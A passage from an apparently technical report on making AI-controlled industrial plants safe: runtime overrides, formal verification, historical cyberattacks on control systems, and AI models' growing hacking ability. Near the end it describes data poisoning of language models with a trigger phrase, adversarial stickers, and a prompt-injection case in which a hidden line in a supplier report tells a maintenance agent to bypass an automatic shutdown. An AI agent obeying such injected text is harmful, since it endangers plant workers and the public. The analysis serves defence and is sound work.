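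Needless switching is a more common problem. The override cuts the feed at 18.2 bar, the pressure falls to 18.1, and the network takes over again. This cycle, which engineers call chattering, repeats every few seconds and wears out the valve. A simple remedy is to keep the baseline controller active until the pressure has stayed below, say, 17 bar for a minute. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands in changing proportions instead of switching abruptly.

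Hobbs and colleagues also recommend barrier functions to eliminate chattering. But in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) list chattering as a drawback of safety filters that optimise commands during operation, so it makes sense to test any such filter on the real valve. They are more concerned with recoverable regions that are too small, which also cause needless switching. They propose constructing the region during operation to fit current conditions, and choosing among several baseline controllers.

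False alarms matter because people switch off systems that annoy them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

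Yang and Wang's monitor for a pedestrian detector raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but they calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a car that met 30 such scenarios a day would brake unnecessarily about once a day.

A wrong physical model is more dangerous because everything appears to work. Suppose scale on the cooling coils reduces the cooling in the simplified reactor from 0.3 to 0.1 bar per second. The pressure can then rise by up to 0.7 bar per second, and an override set to 18.2 bar lets it reach 20.6 bar. Engineers can guard against this by measuring the cooling regularly and calculating the region for the worst cooling they would tolerate. Some baseline controllers also estimate the difference between the model and reality while they run and compensate for it. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021)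 describes two of them, L1-Simplex for linear errors in the model and RSimplex for non-linear ones.

Sometimes the baseline cannot recover the process. The monitor may switch to it too late. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) emphasises that the monitor has to act before the process reaches a state where the baseline's guarantees no longer hold. The baseline may also depend on equipment that has broken. If the cooling pump has failed, for example, cutting the feed still leaves a vessel full of reacting liquid. The monitor should therefore track the pump's condition and limit how much unreacted liquid the network can let build up. A second baseline, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, also helps. A related system that prevents collisions between aircraft can choose from nine escape manoeuvres.

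### Unfamiliar inputs and invisible hazards

An override triggered by pressure alone acts only after the network's mistakes have affected the vessel. An operating-domain monitor can act earlier, when the inputs stop resembling the training data. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a learned controller should keep control authority only while the assumptions that support its safety hold.

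The simplest monitor checks each input against its range in the training data, but it misses unusual combinations of inputs. If the data cover temperatures from 60 to 120 °C and pressures from 5 to 18 bar, then 65 °C and 17 bar are both within range, even if the two never occurred together. A better monitor measures how far the current combination is from the nearest combinations in the training data and hands control to the baseline controller when the distance is too great.

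For camera images, the monitor is usually another learned model that estimates how unfamiliar each image is. Yang and Wang point out that such detectors depend on their underlying model and data and offer no firm guarantee. They are useful as an early warning, but the system still needs an override as a backup.

Simple monitors cannot detect some hazards. A geometric obstacle detector can register an object on the road, but it cannot distinguish a child about to run from a plastic bag. It may also miss a low object far away. *Synergistic Simplex* handles distant objects by limiting the car's speed so that it can stop within the range where detection is certain. Where the monitor cannot predict behaviour, the system needs a narrower operating domain, such as a motorway without pedestrians. On the reactor, every sensor reading may be normal until a contaminated delivery of raw material reacts,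 so the plant has to test each delivery before it reaches the feed pipe.

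## Proving properties of code and neural networks

The trip and the override protect the reactor only if their few lines of code are correct, and even a small program has too many possible inputs to test. If the trip reads four 16-bit sensor values, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program or network satisfies a stated property for every input the proof covers.

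For the trip, the property might be that the program commands the valve to close whenever the measured pressure is above 20 bar. The specification is this property written in mathematical notation. The proof also needs a model of the machine, which defines what each instruction does, and assumptions about everything else, for example that the memory keeps the values the program stores. If a crust blocks the pipe to the sensor, the measured pressure stays low and the vessel bursts, even though the proof is correct.

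A proof is still the best argument that a simple protection channel contains no faults. The remaining doubt is mostly about the specification and the assumptions, which people can review.

### From range checks to complete proofs

Static analysis examines code without running it. A common form tracks the range of values each variable can take. Suppose the trip adds three pressure readings, each between 0 and 25,000 millibar, to compute their average. The sum can reach 75,000, which is too large for a 16-bit number, so the analyser reports a possible overflow without needing a test case. But it also raises false alarms, because it may consider combinations of values that never occur together.

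In 2003, Astrée, a static analyser developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, proved automatically that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as overflows and divisions by zero. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary PC. Astrée checks only for errors that would be wrong in any program, so software that steered the aircraft the wrong way would still pass if it had no run-time errors.

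Model checking can handle properties specific to the system, such as "the valve never reopens until an operator has pressed reset". Engineers describe the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and the model checker explores every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there. This makes it well suited to finding race conditions, which tests can easily miss. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰ combined states, and twenty have up to 10²⁰. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) surveys ways around this, including discarding detail and skipping equivalent states, and finds that each has unavoidable limits because the underlying problems are intractable.

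With a proof assistant, people can prove almost any property they can state, but they have to write the proof themselves in a formal language. A program then checks every step.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls what each may access. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code always behaves as its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created it, puts the code at 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the proof at 200,000 lines, or a stack of paper half a metre high. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Verifying the kernel itself took about 12 of these, according to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which estimates the cost at $350 per line of code.

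The same paper reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. A specification ten times as large would take a hundred times the work. Splitting it into ten independent parts would reduce that to ten times the work, which is a strong reason to build protection from small, separate modules. Changes also take a lot of work. Donaldson cites one new kernel feature that required about a person-year of re-verification.

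The seL4 Foundation advises readers to worry about the proof's assumptions rather than the proof itself. The original proof assumed that the assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the guarantee holds only if their drivers are also verified. In the second half of 2026, release 17.0.0 fixed security problems in unverified versions of the kernel and in code outside the scope of the proofs. Anthropic had reported a number of these problems, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. This audit concentrated on the unproven parts, which is good evidence for the method, but a plant that runs seL4 still has to install the fixes.

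Each proof also applies only to particular processors and settings. Engineers did not complete the proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors stops one program from obtaining another's data without permission until 2026. The same year, they finished proving the correctness, on RISC-V processors, of the version that lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor. That version is the relevant one for a plant that runs the reactor's neural network and its override on the same computer.

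DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of separation against attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter on seL4, then gave a team of professional attackers six weeks and full control of the camera's partition, far more access than a real attacker would start with. The team could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight controls. In a 2017 flight, an attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

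Six weeks without a break-in would be weak evidence by itself, since a better team might have succeeded with another week. It is stronger evidence when combined with a proof, because the break-in attempts test the assumptions that the proof leaves open. The engineers only had to verify the parts of the onboard software that kept the rest contained.

### A network with two units

Neural networks need a different method, since nobody can read a specification out of their numbers. The usual question is whether, for all inputs in some region, the output satisfies a property. A tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, shows how tools answer it:

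y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU is the most common building block of the networks that these tools handle. It passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Engineers call a unit active when its input is positive. They might want to prove, for example, that y never exceeds 2.

The simplest approach tracks the range of each value, as a static analyser does. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The two units cannot both reach 2, since one would need x₂ = 1 and the other x₂ = −1, but tracking each range separately loses this constraint.

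Linear bound propagation keeps it. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing both units with their lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

x₂ cancels out, and y is at most 3. That is better, though still not enough.

The tool now splits the problem according to whether the first unit is active. If it is inactive, it contributes nothing, and the line for the second unit gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further splitting. If the first unit is active, the bound is still 3, so the tool splits again on the second unit. If both are active, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The property holds for every input. The bound of 2 is exact, because y equals 2 whenever x₁ = 1.

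This alternation of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. It needed three cases here instead of four because one bound settled two cases together. This reduction is essential in larger networks, since 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible patterns of active and inactive units. Over a small region of inputs, however, most units do not switch between active and inactive, and a good bound can rule out a huge number of patterns at once.

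Tools also look for counterexamples. If the engineers had asked the tool to prove y ≤ 1.5, trying x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would have refuted it immediately.

### How large a network can tools verify?

The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units, to replace a very large lookup table. Each network takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions and motion and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property to prove is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score.

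Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked such properties in 2017 with a tool called Reluplex. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. Reluplex considered a ReLU unit's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Progress since then has been fast. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The engineering software company MathWorks has offered it through one of its products since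 2026.

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%), with time limits averaging less than two and a half minutes per query. The results below are a selection.

| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
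| Predicts flows in a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% figure somewhat overstates α,β-CROWN's ability. Almost a third of the queries concern two networks with about 4,000 parameters each, and the tool settled all of these queries. Without them, its share is 91%. The participants also chose the benchmarks by vote, and many of the benchmarks had appeared in earlier years. The tool settled 63% of a set of 60 queries that one organiser selected partly for their difficulty.

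A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table was not hard to verify, because some of its queries change only a single pixel, which leaves most units fixed. SuperSimple, a basic entry that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, settled 1,551 queries. An engineer can reasonably expect a definite answer within minutes for many small control networks.

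### The network and the plant together

A property of the network is useful to the plant's owner only if it implies something about the vessel. Daggitt (2025) divides the argument connecting the two into a proof about the environment, a proof about the network, and a proof that the network's inputs and outputs represent the physical quantities used in the other two proofs.

In the simplified reactor described earlier, cooling can balance a feed of 3 litres per second. Suppose a tool proves that the network never commands a higher feed when the measured pressure is 16 bar or more, whatever the other readings are. The pressure can still rise by 0.5 bar per second during the three-second delay, and the sensor may read 0.3 bar too low. The pressure can therefore reach at most 16 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 17.8 bar, so the network never triggers the override at 18.2 bar.

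The connection between the two proofs is easy to overlook. Networks usually receive scaled inputs, so the program might divide the pressure by 25, and the proof about the network would then cover inputs from 0.64 (16 bar) upwards. If a technician fits a sensor with a wider range and the program now divides by 32, an input of 0.64 means 20.5 bar. Both proofs are still valid, but the guarantee now starts above the trip's limit. Daggitt's slides show question marks in place of a standard tool for connecting the proofs.

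Many processes have no such simple rule. Tools then use reachability analysis, as for the recoverable region, but allow for every command the network could give at each time step. To keep the calculation manageable, they enclose the set of possible states after each step in a simpler, larger shape, and the excess accumulates. If each step makes the set 5% too wide, after 50 steps it is more than eleven times its true width, and the tool can no longer rule out an accident that would never happen.

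Alternatively, engineers can use the Lyapunov method, as they already do for baseline controllers, to prove that an energy-like quantity always falls. The 2026 competition included 80 such queries for a network that flies a small quadrotor. The winner proved 68 and refuted the other 12. But the benchmark's designers had replaced the equations of flight with another small neural network to suit the tools, so the proofs apply to the real aircraft only to the extent that this second network matches the aircraft's behavior.

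### What the proofs leave out

Engineers would like to prove that a network processing camera images recognises every runway, or every missile, but nobody knows how to write that property as a specification. It would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which of all possible images show a runway, and engineers use a network because they do not have such a definition.

They usually prove robustness instead, meaning that the answer stays the same when a known image changes slightly. The changes are often tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but this is little evidence about a robot that moves by a metre. Another benchmark allows each colour value in a photograph to change by 2 steps out of 255. Its developers trained a network specially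 to make such proofs possible. It classified 84% of the photographs correctly, but they could prove robustness for only 66%. With changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a similar network fell to 57% and 35%.

A more ambitious approach generates the images. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Researchers put a second network in front of it that draws the view from the aircraft's position and heading, so a tool can cover every position in a range instead of small changes to a few photographs. The proof holds only for images that the second network draws, so it doesn't cover a wet runway at sunset if the network never draws one.

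Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Borderline results still depend on the software that runs the network. If the reactor needs a limit of 3 litres per second, engineers can allow for rounding by proving a limit of 2.9, provided they know the rounding error is less than 0.1. Some tools also account for rounding in the proof itself.

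Finally, many networks are too large to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard. The two in the competition's image benchmark have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, while language models have billions. Proof assistants don't solve this problem. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the assistant. For a language model that advises operators, engineers can prove properties of the software that limits its commands, but not of the model.

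### AI as the author of code and proofs

Proof assistants suit AI unusually well because an ordinary program checks any proof a language model proposes, so a wrong proposal wastes time but does no harm. Donaldson spent over a decade on formal methods before turning to testing because it scaled better. He considers the models of late 2025 a step change, and with their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before.

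seL4 has become a test for such systems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics card, proved 52% of 660 theorems from the kernel's proof. The best earlier result was 27%. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a language model with conventional tools. The model suggests the next step, and the tools repair rejected steps, rank the possible continuations and finish off simple goals. One of its examples is a theorem that swapping two access rights in the kernel's memory leaves no pointer to something that no longer exists. The system proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in its benchmark.

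The two percentages come from different sets of theorems, so they don't show which system is better. They also overstate how much of a new kernel either system could verify alone, because people had already written the theorems and arranged them so that each followed from earlier ones, which is a large part of the work. The seL4 proofs have also been public since 2014, so the models may have been trained on some of them. General-purpose models have improved since these tests, though, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't eventually prove the remaining theorems.

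AI can also write code that formal verifiers then check. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes Forge, a system by Wei and colleagues that sends AI-written code through three such verifiers and returns any errors to the model. All 15 trial runs ended in verified code, half of them within two rounds. Fifteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, but a failure here means that the system produces no verified program, which is much better than producing a faulty one.

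The article also says that regulators of safety-critical software require machine-checkable evidence of correctness. This is not true in general, since DO-178C lets developers rely on tests. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), a panel's organisers complain that there is still resistance in certification schemes to making formal verification mandatory.

AI now writes verification tools as well. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 queries in the main part, 56 fewer than the winner. The organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect.

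### Does the specification become the hard part?

When a proof took 12 person-years, the people writing it had plenty of time to think about what they were proving. If an AI can produce one overnight, the specification may get much less attention, and a proof checker cannot catch mistakes in it. Donaldson therefore wants people to review and test specifications more carefully than before. He also disagrees with formal methods advocates' old claim that specifications are easy to write.

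Suppose the reactor's owner asks an AI for trip software with a proof that the feed valve is closed whenever the pressure exceeds 20 bar. A program that always keeps the valve closed satisfies this perfectly. A human programmer would see that the plant is supposed to make something, but an automatic search for code that passes the checker has no reason to avoid the shortcut. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes that a specification should set two limits:

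L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_system is the set of behaviours the system can produce. L_max contains everything the system is permitted to do, and L_min everything it must be able to do. For the trip, L_min would include opening the valve when the pressure is normal and the operator has pressed reset, so the program that never opens the valve would fail.

Engineers can look for weak specifications by introducing errors into the program. If they change a pressure limit in the code from 20 bar to 25 bar and the proof still succeeds, the specification has a gap. They can also check whether the specification would have forbidden what went wrong in past incidents. Neither method reveals hazards that nobody thought of, so the specification still depends on the quality of the hazard analysis.

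When proofs take less work, more of the difficulty lies in the specification, at least for conventional code. An owner who can repeat a proof in a day also has less reason to keep an outdated specification. The shift is smaller for neural networks because computing time still limits what tools can prove, and Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change this.

### When aviation trusts a tool

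In civil aviation, a tool must be formally approved, or "qualified", if it replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output. DO-330, a companion document, sets five levels of rigour. The strictest applies to tools that could insert an error into level A software, such as a code generator whose unchecked output runs on the aircraft. Developing such a tool takes about as much care as developing the flight software. A tool that can only miss an error, such as a test analyser, usually needs the lightest level, though the requirements rise if developers use its results to justify skipping other work. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, also requires the method to be sound, meaning that it never confirms a property that may be false, and requires developers to justify their assumptions.

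A language model that writes flight code could hardly meet the strictest level of tool qualification, because nobody can trace its behaviour to requirements. But the model needs no qualification if developers check its code as thoroughly as they would a person's. Similarly, a model that writes proofs needs no qualification if a qualified proof checker verifies them.

Neural network verifiers offer weaker assurance. When one refutes a property, it supplies an input that anyone can run through the network. When it reports that a property holds, it usually supplies nothing to check, and the tools are complex programs with bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They want future competitions to require a proof with every confirmed property. A small, separate program could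 then check the proof, so engineers would no longer have to trust the verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

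## Defending the system against attackers

The failure rates and test results described so far assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. If inputs arrive at random, a controller that receives ten inputs a second and fails on one in a billion will fail about once every three years. An attacker who knows the failing input can send it at any time, and repeatedly.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over the demands a plant normally meets, so it doesn't apply to a demand that an attacker has chosen because the trip fails on it. The attacker can look for such a demand in private by buying the same controller and trying millions of inputs. Passing a test of 7,500 random demands is weak evidence that this search would find nothing.

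Attackers also break the assumption of independence. Suppose that once in 100 years an attacker takes over the reactor's network, drives up the pressure and disables the trip at the same time. Only the relief valve is left, with its PFD of 10⁻². Attacks alone then cause 0.01 × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ burst vessels a year, fifty times the tolerable rate. If the trip has no network connection and keeps its original PFD of 2 × 10⁻³, the same attack causes only 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

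An attack rate such as "once in 100 years" is invented, and the system's owner has no good way to measure it, because attackers change their targets and methods. Security engineers therefore usually ask what an attacker with given skills and resources could reach. Proofs hold up better against attackers than failure rates do, because they cover every input, including the one an attacker would choose. The attacker then has to target the proof's assumptions, as is the case with machine-checked operating system kernels.

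### Easy to reach, slow to fix

Many industrial protocols date from a time when only people on site could send commands. Modbus, published in 1979 and still common, has no way to check who sent a command. Newer protocols can, but many controllers in service are too old to run them.

Attackers may not need a software flaw. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group that has been entering programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. US agencies believe the group has links to Iran. The intruders install the manufacturer's configuration software on rented computers and connect to controllers exposed on the internet. The FBI found that they had copied project files and falsified data on operators' displays.

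The owner may not know that a controller is exposed if an outside contractor connected it. Water Online's *ICS Cybersecurity 101* describes how pumps and relays that once worked in isolation now exchange data with cloud dashboards, tablets and vendors' service portals.

Fixes are slow because patches have to wait for an outage, and even looking for weaknesses is risky. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that unexpected network traffic can interfere with industrial equipment, so even a failed attack or a careless security scan may disrupt a plant.

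The damage in 2026 has been limited so far. In August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and that officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The Telegraph reported that a British power plant shut down for four days after a break-in, with no effect on the wider supply.

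### Five attacks

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. It reached Siemens PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant had no internet connection, so the program probably came in on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. Windows' check of driver signatures also failed to stop it, because the attackers had signed their drivers with keys stolen from two hardware companies.

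On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for up to six hours. They had entered the office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and collected passwords. The companies' remote access required only a password, which let the attackers reach the control systems and open circuit breakers. They also overwrote the software in devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely.

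A year later, attackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour by opening breakers at a single transmission substation. This time a program opened them by itself, using valid commands in the grid's own protocols, and the equipment did not check who had sent the commands. The attackers also tried to disable relays that protect the lines from damage, by exploiting a flaw that Siemens had fixed in 2015. Analysts at the security company Dragos later found that the relays kept working only because a mistake in the attackers' code had sent this part of the attack to the wrong addresses.

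In 2017, the Triton malware reached a safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers could access the safety controllers from the rest of the plant's network. A key switch on each controller can block changes to its program, but staff had left it in the programming position. The attack was discovered because one of the changes failed a comparison between a controller's redundant processors, and the system shut the plant down as designed. If the change had worked, the attackers might have been able to disable safety trips without anyone noticing until one was needed.

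*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) has a section on the most recent of the five, the attack on 29 December 2025 on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, found that the attackers entered the farms through internet-facing firewalls that allowed remote access without a second proof of identity. They then used factory-set passwords to damage the software of controllers and communication devices. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. At the heat and power plant, security software stopped a program designed to erase the computers.

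Governments or researchers have linked all five attacks to states, and most of them took months of preparation. Yet many of the barriers that failed were ordinary, such as a password or a key switch. The attackers spent much of their effort learning how the equipment worked, which is the task AI can help an attacker with most.

### AI as the attacker's tool

In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. Attackers were using AI to write scripts from public information about these programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. They searched the internet for exposed PLCs with outdated software or weak passwords. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The targeted models include the F-series, which Siemens builds for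 safety functions.

The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later attacks. They list manipulated emergency shutdowns and damaged equipment as possible effects, but report no case of either. They don't say how many sites were affected, and Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, notes that they name no culprit. Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI contributed, because the scripts use public software libraries and known weaknesses. The agencies judge that AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time such work requires. An industry expert likewise told Sabin that attackers used to need the device itself or long study of its manuals.

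Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, measured how well AI models plan attacks on these systems. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts, and three others that the researchers placed at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models with downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%.

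Nobody carried out these plans, so the test does not account for equipment that behaves differently from its manual or operators who notice something odd. Frenos sells protection against such attacks and did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check. However, Sabin reports that the models worked with a fairly simple setup, and a better one might have raised their scores.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has AI models attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, from start to finish. AISI has one range with an industrial target, Cooling Tower. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with control equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer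 version had solved the range.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A corporate network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A small network with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

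Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. In both of the older cyber ranges, the model also started with access to the network, which nobody was defending.

Zero Energy, the newest range, is much harder. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as an ordinary company network, despite its name, and says its builders left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that building and securing it took five months. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

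AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same results from the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result also doesn't cover the last part of an industrial attack, which is getting from the office network to a valve. But the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 started in the office network too. A plant that relies on a well-secured office network as its main barrier should take Zero Energy seriously.

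How defenders respond to an intrusion can make a large difference to its outcome. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that CISA staged attacks on a water facility and a government organisation, and the attackers got into both. The water facility quickly spotted and isolated them, while the government organisation had security alerts but failed to act on them. Two organisations are far too few to compare the sectors.

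*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. None of them exploited a new kind of weakness. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC said it expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Plant owners can therefore no longer assume a weakness is safe just because few people know how to exploit it.

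### The learned component as a target

Attackers can also target the reactor's neural network, most simply by falsifying the data it reads. The override's threshold of 18.2 bar allows for a sensor that reads 0.3 bar too low. If an attacker makes the override's sensor read another 2 bar too low, the pressure can reach 18.2 + 0.3 + 2 + 1.5 = 22 bar. The allowance for ordinary sensor error does not protect against this tampering, but a separate sensor wired directly to the trip does, as long as the attacker cannot reach it.

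Falsified data can look normal. An adversarial input, for example, is one that an attacker has changed slightly in a way chosen to mislead a network. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 pixel values, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. If random noise raises or lowers each pixel by 1%, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by only as much as if about 100 pixels (√10,000) had all shifted it in the same direction. An attacker can make all 10,000 changes shift the total in the same direction, which has 100 times the effect. Good results with random noise are therefore no evidence that a network can resist an attacker. The reactor's network has only three inputs, so the same calculation gives a factor of less than two, and crude falsification is the bigger danger.

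Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested such an attack on a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They arranged a few black and white stickers on the sign so that a network would classify it as a speed limit sign. The network did so in every laboratory test and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They knew the network's inner workings and attacked a small sign classifier on its own, without the maps, tracking and other sensors of a complete car. Proofs of robustness directly address such attacks, but most cover only changes much smaller than stickers.

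In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data. The reactor's network learns from the plant's archive, so someone who can write to the archive can teach it that a rare combination of readings calls for full feed. The network would behave normally in every test that didn't include that combination. Freezing the network before use doesn't help, because the damage is already in its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

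In 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The planted text made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

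The experiment is evidence against the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large data sets safer. It tested only a simple trigger, not more complicated behaviour or networks that control equipment. A plant's archive is also easier to guard than the public internet, because the owner knows which sensors should be writing to it.

The archive also needs protection because, as CISA warns, attackers can use operating data collected in one place to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. Stolen weights are useful in a similar way, since a thief can search a private copy of the network, without setting off alarms, for inputs that make it fail. Attackers who can replace the weights don't need to search for such inputs, because they can make the plant run an untested network that is still labeled as the one that passed.

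Language models have a particular weakness to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model processes. The attack can work because the model receives its real instructions and this material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose an AI agent reads maintenance reports and schedules repairs. An attacker could hide a line in a supplier's report telling the agent to bypass an automatic shutdown for a sensor check. The attacker would not need a password because the agent is already logged in to the system.

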